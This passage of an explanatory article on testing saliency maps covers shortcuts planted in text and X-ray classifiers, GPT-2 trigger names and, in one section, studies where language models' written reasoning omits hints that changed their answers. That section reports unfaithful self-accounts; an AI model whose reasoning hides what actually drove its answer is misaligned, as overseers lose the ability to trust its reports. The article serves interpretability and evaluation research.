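These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. The researchers then trained an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence, and BERT, an early transformer.

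Before computing any maps, they checked that the models used the shortcut. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, each of these models was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label.

Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that a map ranks at the top. For a two-token shortcut, 0.5 means that on average one of the two was among the top two. These are the results for the short film reviews:

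| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder as reference | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
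| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method depends on both the model and the shortcut. The plain gradient was almost perfect for BERT but missed about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but fewer than a third of them in BERT. A method that does well on an easy shortcut can also do worse on a harder one. On the longer reviews, the precision of gradient times input for the LSTM fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context.

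The first two rows differ only in how they reduce a gradient to one score. Models represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient has a value for each number. If those values are 3 and −3, their mean is 0, while the gradient's length is about 4.2. Because values can cancel in the mean, using it instead of the length lowered precision for a single token in BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. The choice of reference also affected Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.71 for ordered pairs in BERT with the placeholder and 0.14 with the token that normally fills empty space.

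Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small gaps in the table mean little. The protocol also scores maps only for models that use the shortcut. It can therefore detect misses but not false alarms, which were the more serious problem with watermarks in photos.

### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues came closer to a test with edited pairs. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When just 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, the model correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% after the researchers inserted the "negative" actor's name.

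They then took 1,000 positive reviews and made two versions of each, one with the negative actor and one with a random name of the same length. They scored the saliency of the name in both versions and measured how well the scores separated shortcut names from random ones. LIME and their own method both did better than Integrated Gradients. Their method selects the attention heads that most affect the logit difference between the two labels, then multiplies each token's attention weight by its effect on that difference, so a name with a large weight but no effect on the label would score near zero.

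Misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, but by only 6 after the researchers switched off the selected heads, so those heads seem to be responsible for most of the shortcut. But the researchers pooled the scores for each kind of name instead of subtracting one score from the other within each pair. They also warn that their method can highlight a full stop just because the model has gathered information from the whole sentence there.

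### Hints that change the answer

Experiments on newer language models often compare a model's responses to an input before and after an edit, usually without saliency maps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models multiple-choice questions and recorded their answers. They then added a hint towards an answer the model hadn't given, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they treated the hint as having influenced it.

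The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but for every model, dataset and type of hint, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the switches. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looks separately at the "thinking" text that reasoning models produce first and at their final answers. In 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, the thinking text referred to the hint in 87.9% and the answer text in 32.9%. Neither text is a complete record of what the model relied on, so a faithful token map would be useful.

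A switch is good evidence of reliance, but some switches happen by chance. If a model changes its answer to 12% of four-option questions when asked again, it will switch to the hinted answer on about 4% of the questions even without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava avoided random sampling in this experiment by always taking the most likely token. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) samples its answers and keeps only cases where the model was wrong without the hint and gave the hinted, correct answer with it. Adding a placebo sentence of the same length that recommends no answer would show how many switches to expect without the hint.

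The subtraction is also harder because the model writes different reasoning with the hint than without it, so most reasoning tokens in one run have no match in the other. A researcher could put the same reasoning into both prompts, but that would block any influence the hint has through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect can come through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences, so there may be no single token that stands out.

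### Token maps of prompts with hints

Nguyen and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients maps for prompts in which invented experts endorsed a wrong answer. Each prompt contained an expert's credentials, the claim and a multiple-choice question. Five models with about 8 billion parameters each received 855 prompts in each of six layouts. From the positive scores in each map, the researchers calculated

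$$\text{authority share} = \frac{\text{saliency of the credentials and claim}}{\text{saliency of the credentials, claim and question}}.$$

In 29 of 30 combinations of model and layout, the share was higher when the model gave the expert's answer than when it gave the correct one, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. For four of the five models, the claim within the expert's text had a larger share relative to the credentials when the model followed the expert.

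However, each map explains the answer that the model gave, so the two groups of maps explain different outputs. This alone can create a gap. Suppose the correct answer is B and an expert claims C, which always adds 2 to C's logit and nothing to B's:

| | Question adds to B | Question adds to C | Claim adds to C | Model's answer | Authority share for that answer | Claim's effect on C minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
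| First question | 2 | 1 | 2 | C | 67% | +2 |
| Second question | 4 | 1 | 2 | B | 0% | +2 |

The claim has the same effect both times, but the authority share falls from 67% to 0% because the second map explains B. Explaining C minus B in both cases would avoid this. Nguyen and colleagues also count an answer as following the expert if it matches the claim, without checking what the model answers when the claim is absent.

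Another fault of the maps was that the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model. In one example, the opening "The" scored about three times as high as any other token. If a researcher inserts a hint at the start of a prompt, the hint may gain saliency just because it comes first.

The researchers then used the highest-scoring tokens to build a correction to the models' internal activations. With the correction, all five models followed the expert less often, and one went from 96% of the time to 25%. But random guessing among four answers would also match the expert's claim 25% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model went back to judging the question.

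*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared the gradient on the prompt with the gradient on the written reasoning, using only questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the prompt's share of the gradient was lower for Qwen3-8B. But with only two models, an unrelated measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The prompt's share also combines the gradient on the hint with the gradient on the question.

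### The missing comparison

No study appears to have subtracted full token maps of the same prompt with and without an inserted hint. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) comes closest. It computes attribution graphs, which trace influence between a model's internal features, for prompts with small changes in wording. The influence of randomly chosen features changed by 44.6% on average, compared with 40.1% for the features it classes as core and 49.2% for those it classes as variant. If randomly chosen features change this much, a change in one feature's influence is weak evidence that the feature matters.

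A direct test could use a model that answers immediately, so that there is no written reasoning to match. The researcher would make one saliency map with a hint in the input and another with a placebo sentence of the same token length in the same position. Both maps would explain the hinted answer's logit minus the original answer's logit. To measure false alarms, the researcher would also need a second model whose answers the hint doesn't affect.

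## How can a difference map be checked against the model's behaviour?

A researcher can check a token map against a language model's behaviour using a placebo sentence or a second model that ignores the hint. The same checks work for images, where the researcher can also put the original pixels back and see whether the effect goes away.

### A procedure for one suspected shortcut

Suppose a researcher has X-rays of 200 patients without pacemakers, an edited copy of each X-ray with a pacemaker added, and a classifier for "enlarged heart". The researcher should write down the class, the outline of the device and the saliency method before computing any maps, because someone who chooses these afterwards can usually find a combination that looks convincing.

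1. Measure the output change. If the logit hardly moves, there is no effect for a map to locate, and a bright patch over the device needs some other explanation. The sample should include both normal-looking and enlarged hearts, because the device may matter in only one of these groups.
2. Make placebo edits of the same X-rays, and compute their output changes and maps too. Traces of editing can explain any effect that the placebo also has.
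3. Move the device, for example from below the left collarbone to below the right. If the saliency stays on the left, the device isn't its source.
4. Repeat the comparison with a saliency method from a different family, such as occlusion after Integrated Gradients. Two gradient methods can share a fault.
5. Repeat it with randomised weights. If saliency over the device rises as much in the random network, the map reflects the edit and not what the classifier learned. The output change from the first step still stands.
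6. Train a second classifier on data where pacemakers are equally common in patients with and without enlarged hearts, so that the device is useless as a shortcut. Its maps show how much saliency an added device gains anyway.

Moving the device is more informative if the researcher also records the model's output. Suppose adding the device below either collarbone raises the score by about 1.5 and the saliency over the device by 0.8. Adding it over the abdomen raises the score by only 0.1 but the saliency by 0.7. Most of the increase in saliency then seems to be a response to a conspicuous object, whether or not the object affects the score. The abdomen is an unrealistic place for a pacemaker, though, so the researcher should also try positions that occur in real patients.

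Training a second classifier takes the most work and may be impossible for a commercial product whose training data is secret, but it is worth doing where possible. If saliency over the device rises by 0.8 in the suspect classifier and by 0.7 in the second one, the map hardly distinguishes a model with the shortcut from one without it. The researcher should also confirm that the device barely changes the second classifier's output, since balanced training data doesn't guarantee this.

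### The restoration test

In the restoration test, the researcher puts the original pixels back inside the device's outline in the edited image and runs the model again. Suppose the original X-ray scores 0.2, the edited copy 1.7, and the edited copy with the region restored 0.3. The edit raised the score by 1.5, and restoring the region removed 1.4 of that. The remaining 0.1 comes from changes elsewhere in the image or from the border of the restored patch.

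Restoration locates the effect more directly than a saliency map does. A saliency map divides credit among pixels by a rule, and another rule may divide it differently. Restoration compares the model's scores for two actual images, so the result doesn't depend on gradients, a reference input or the scaling of a heat map.

Eckstein and colleagues used swaps of this kind to evaluate saliency maps because the effect of deleting the highlighted pixels is harder to interpret. If the model's score falls after a deletion, the model may have lost relevant evidence, or it may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. Swapping in pixels from a matching image makes the second explanation less likely.

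The test is only informative if the edit changed something outside the outline. If someone pasted in a pacemaker and left every other pixel alone, restoring the region recreates the original X-ray and removes the whole change in output for any model. In that case, the researcher can restore only part of the device, such as the leads, or test the map's ranking by restoring the highest-scoring tenth of the changed pixels and comparing the result with a random tenth. If the top-ranked pixels remove 1.0 and the random ones 0.2, the ranking is useful.

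Interactions are harder to handle. Suppose the editor drew a pacemaker and also enlarged the heart slightly. Copying only the device region from the edited image into the original gives a fourth image, which helps separate the effects. The table shows three possible sets of scores.

| Image | Effects add up | Device works partly through the heart | Either change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
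| Original plus device region | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Edited copy, device region restored | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Edited copy | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the effects are additive, the device accounts for 1.4 whether the researcher adds it or removes it. In the next column, adding the device to the original raises the score by 0.7, but removing it from the edited copy lowers the score by 1.4, so its contribution has no single correct figure. In the last column, removing the device from the edited copy does not lower the score, because the larger heart keeps it up. A researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the device had no effect.

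A restored patch can also leave a visible seam. The researcher can measure the seam's effect by restoring the same outline in a placebo copy, which creates a similar seam without removing a device. If this restoration changes the score by 0.5, the 1.4 is not a reliable estimate.

Finally, the test fails for features spread over the whole image, such as a colour tint or signs of the patient's age, because the region to restore would be the entire image, and restoring it would bring back the original.

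### Four combinations of output and map

The output and the saliency over the device can each change or stay the same.

| Output | Saliency over the device | Possible readings | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model uses the device, or it reacts to traces of editing. The score may also have moved for another reason while the map picked up the device's edges. | Placebo edits, restoration |
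| Changes | Stays the same | The model was already sensitive to that spot, or the effect comes from elsewhere in the image. | Look at both maps separately, restoration |
| Stays the same | Changes | Redundancy, cancellation, or a method that highlights any new object. | Patients without other evidence, parts of the device one at a time, randomised weights |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model ignores the device, or uses it only together with evidence that these patients lack. | Other groups of patients |

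The second row includes shortcuts with a fixed position. In Birchfield's test with a white square in the corner, the Grad-CAM map usually peaked in that corner even without the square, so adding the square could change the prediction without moving the peak.

Redundancy means that other evidence, such as an enlarged heart, had already raised the score to its maximum. The researcher can detect this by adding the device to X-rays with normal-looking hearts, where the score would jump. Using the device as a shortcut is dangerous because it causes false alarms in patients who have the device but normal-looking hearts.

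The effects of the device's parts can cancel out, for example if the metal case raises the score by 1.2 and the leads lower it by 1.2. Testing each part alone would show both effects. These effects could matter if an X-ray cuts off the shoulder and shows only the leads.

### Removing the lungs, or everything else

Restoration requires an edited pair, so researchers must already suspect a particular feature. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) needed to know only which part of the image should matter. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, labelled for five conditions, and 1,345 photos of the back of the eye, labelled for glaucoma. In the eye photos, the relevant part is the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

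They made five versions of each dataset:

- the full images
- images without the lungs or disc, cut out along the exact outline
- images without the whole rectangle around the lungs or disc
- images with only the lungs or disc
- images with only that rectangle

The researchers trained networks on each of the five versions of the X-rays and tested them on all five. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the rectangle containing the lungs removed still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60.

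These results show that information about the disease is available outside the lungs, but not that a normally trained network uses it. The networks trained on full X-rays are better evidence of that use, because for every condition they did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. Some scores on lungs alone were close to chance.

Not all of this is a shortcut, because the heart is outside the lung outlines, fluid can collect just beyond them, and a lung-shaped hole still shows the shape of the lung. To find out how much a person could see, Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident a sample of the images. The images without the lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found only two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are removed.

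They also tested the networks on full X-rays from another collection. Networks trained without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, and networks trained on only the exact lung outlines did about as badly (0.53 to 0.60). The first group's low scores might mean that those networks had learned cues specific to PadChest, but they could also be due to the switch to full images, which neither group had seen in training.

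The eye photos looked much less worrying, because the AUCs were what one would expect from networks that use the disc. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc, 0.68 for full photos, 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 with the rectangle around the disc removed. The researchers then enlarged the cut-outs for one class at a time. For the network trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. Doctors look at the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc, and the disc's size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. An enlarged cut-out also shows a ring of the surrounding retina, so the network may have responded to the ring instead, but that isn't a sign of glaucoma either.

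### What the SHAP maps missed

Sourget and colleagues also computed SHAP maps by covering segments of the image, with 1,000 model evaluations per map. One map for "enlarged heart" highlighted a pacemaker, and the researchers saw that the model used the heart as well. Maps are good at revealing this kind of shortcut because a person can recognise the object and understand why it goes with the disease.

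The maps were less helpful elsewhere. For X-rays without the lungs, they highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no reason the researchers could see. For the eye photos, they highlighted the optic disc but didn't show whether the network was using the ratio of cup to disc or only the disc's size. They also highlighted the boundary of the eye, which looks different in photos from the dataset's three cameras. Sourget and colleagues add that a map of one image may not reveal a cue that is spread across the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

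In the glaucoma example, removing the disc lowered performance and the maps highlighted the disc, so both checks indicated that the network was using the right location. Only changing the size of the cut-out showed that the network might be using the wrong property of that location. The equivalent test for a pacemaker would be to vary its size, brightness or shape while leaving it in place.

### Better maps don't guarantee a better model

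Once researchers have found a shortcut, they may retrain the model and compute new maps. Some training methods penalise the model for saliency outside a region that experts have marked. If saliency then moves from the pacemaker to the heart, researchers may conclude that the model no longer uses the shortcut.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected this to be true but found that it often wasn't. In one experiment, a network had to detect enlarged hearts, and 90% of the positive training images came from one hospital collection. In another, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images showed the chest from one direction. The test data reversed each pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

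The paper compares ordinary training with four alternatives. GradMask and "right for the right reasons" (RRR) both penalise gradients outside the marked region. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises any difference this makes to the network's internal activations. The fourth alternative just trains on the shuffled images. The table gives the AUC and the overlap between the marked region and the highest-scoring pixels of the plain gradient map, where 1 is a perfect match, all averaged over ten training runs.

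| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For enlarged hearts, training on shuffled images gave the highest AUC without improving the maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap for pneumonia, but its AUC was no better than guessing.

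The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 on reversed data means that it relied heavily on the direction of the X-ray, so the rise to 0.49 suggests that GradMask weakened this shortcut. But the network still hadn't learned to detect pneumonia reliably.

Viviano and colleagues found a strong link between overlap and AUC in artificial images, where the task was to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in a corner. Real shortcuts may not have such a clear location. In the heart experiment, the marked region was just a circle that left out the edges of the X-ray, so the model could still use any sign of the hospital inside the circle. The researchers also caution that their training sets were small and the shifts between training and test data were large.

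### Does steering saliency change behaviour?

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with planted shortcuts. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the item, or a tint over the whole image. The table compares two ways of using the outline of the clothing in training, and shows the largest average gains in percentage points.

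| Training method | Accuracy when the shortcut is random | Share of saliency on the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise saliency outside the outline, or match the map to it | At most +1.6 | Up to +14 |
| Also train on images that show only the clothing | Up to +4.8 | More modest gains |

Steering therefore changed the maps much more than the model's behaviour. The small gains in accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the same test split.

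Dembinsky and colleagues directly checked what each network relied on by testing it on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone shifted networks away from the shortcut most clearly when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing.

The improvement in the maps also depended on the saliency method. The training penalised plain gradients, and maps from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients improved similarly. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. If a researcher checks a retrained model with two gradient methods, both maps may look better merely because the training penalised gradients.

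Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that the usual gradient penalty is weak because it is computed only at the training image. For example, a model's score might stay at 0 until a pacemaker in the image reaches half its full brightness, then climb to 1. For an image without a pacemaker, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though adding the device would raise the score by 1.

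Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient that occurs anywhere within a set distance of the image:

$$\max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

Here $m$ marks the pixels that should not matter, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\xi$ is a change to those pixels of size at most $\epsilon$. If the gradient stays below $\delta$ all the way from the original to the edited copy, the output can't change by more than $\delta$ times the size of the edit. Adding a device that brightens 400 pixels by 0.6 each is an edit of size $0.6\sqrt{400} = 12$, so with $\delta = 0.01$ it could change the score by at most 0.12.

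Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, searching for bad ones, or calculating an upper limit. Only the upper limit gives a guarantee, and only for changes no larger than $\epsilon$. Accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher on average than with earlier methods. This is consistent with the results of Dembinsky and colleagues, who penalised the gradient only at the image. A penalty on saliency can change the model's behaviour if it limits how much the output can change, but making the map look better at one point doesn't impose that limit.

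### Measuring a repair by its own map

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, trained X-ray classifiers to produce heat maps that a second network couldn't tell from outlines of the lungs. They define "framing sensitivity" as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings of the evidence change, but they calculate it as the share of the heat map that lies outside the lungs, without using the prediction. Their training pushes the heat map into the lungs, so a better score mainly shows that the training met its objective.

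Batchuluun and colleagues also report better classification and fewer changed predictions when they rotated the images. Both results measure behaviour, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut at the border would still help. They caution that a concentrated heat map is not direct proof of a correct classification. A direct test of framing sensitivity would swap the borders between X-rays, leave the lungs unchanged, and count how many predictions change.

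Maps and behaviour often improve together. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in photos where smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. They then applied several methods for reducing bias. Most of the methods that changed the network itself reduced both the saliency around the necktie and the difference in error rates between people with and without one.

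Another method only moved the threshold at which a score counts as a smile. This changed the classifier's decisions but not the saliency maps, because the maps explain the score and the threshold is applied afterwards. Similarly, a hospital could require a higher score before flagging an enlarged heart in patients with pacemakers. It would get fewer false alarms, but the pacemaker would still add 1.5 to the score, so the difference map should stay the same.
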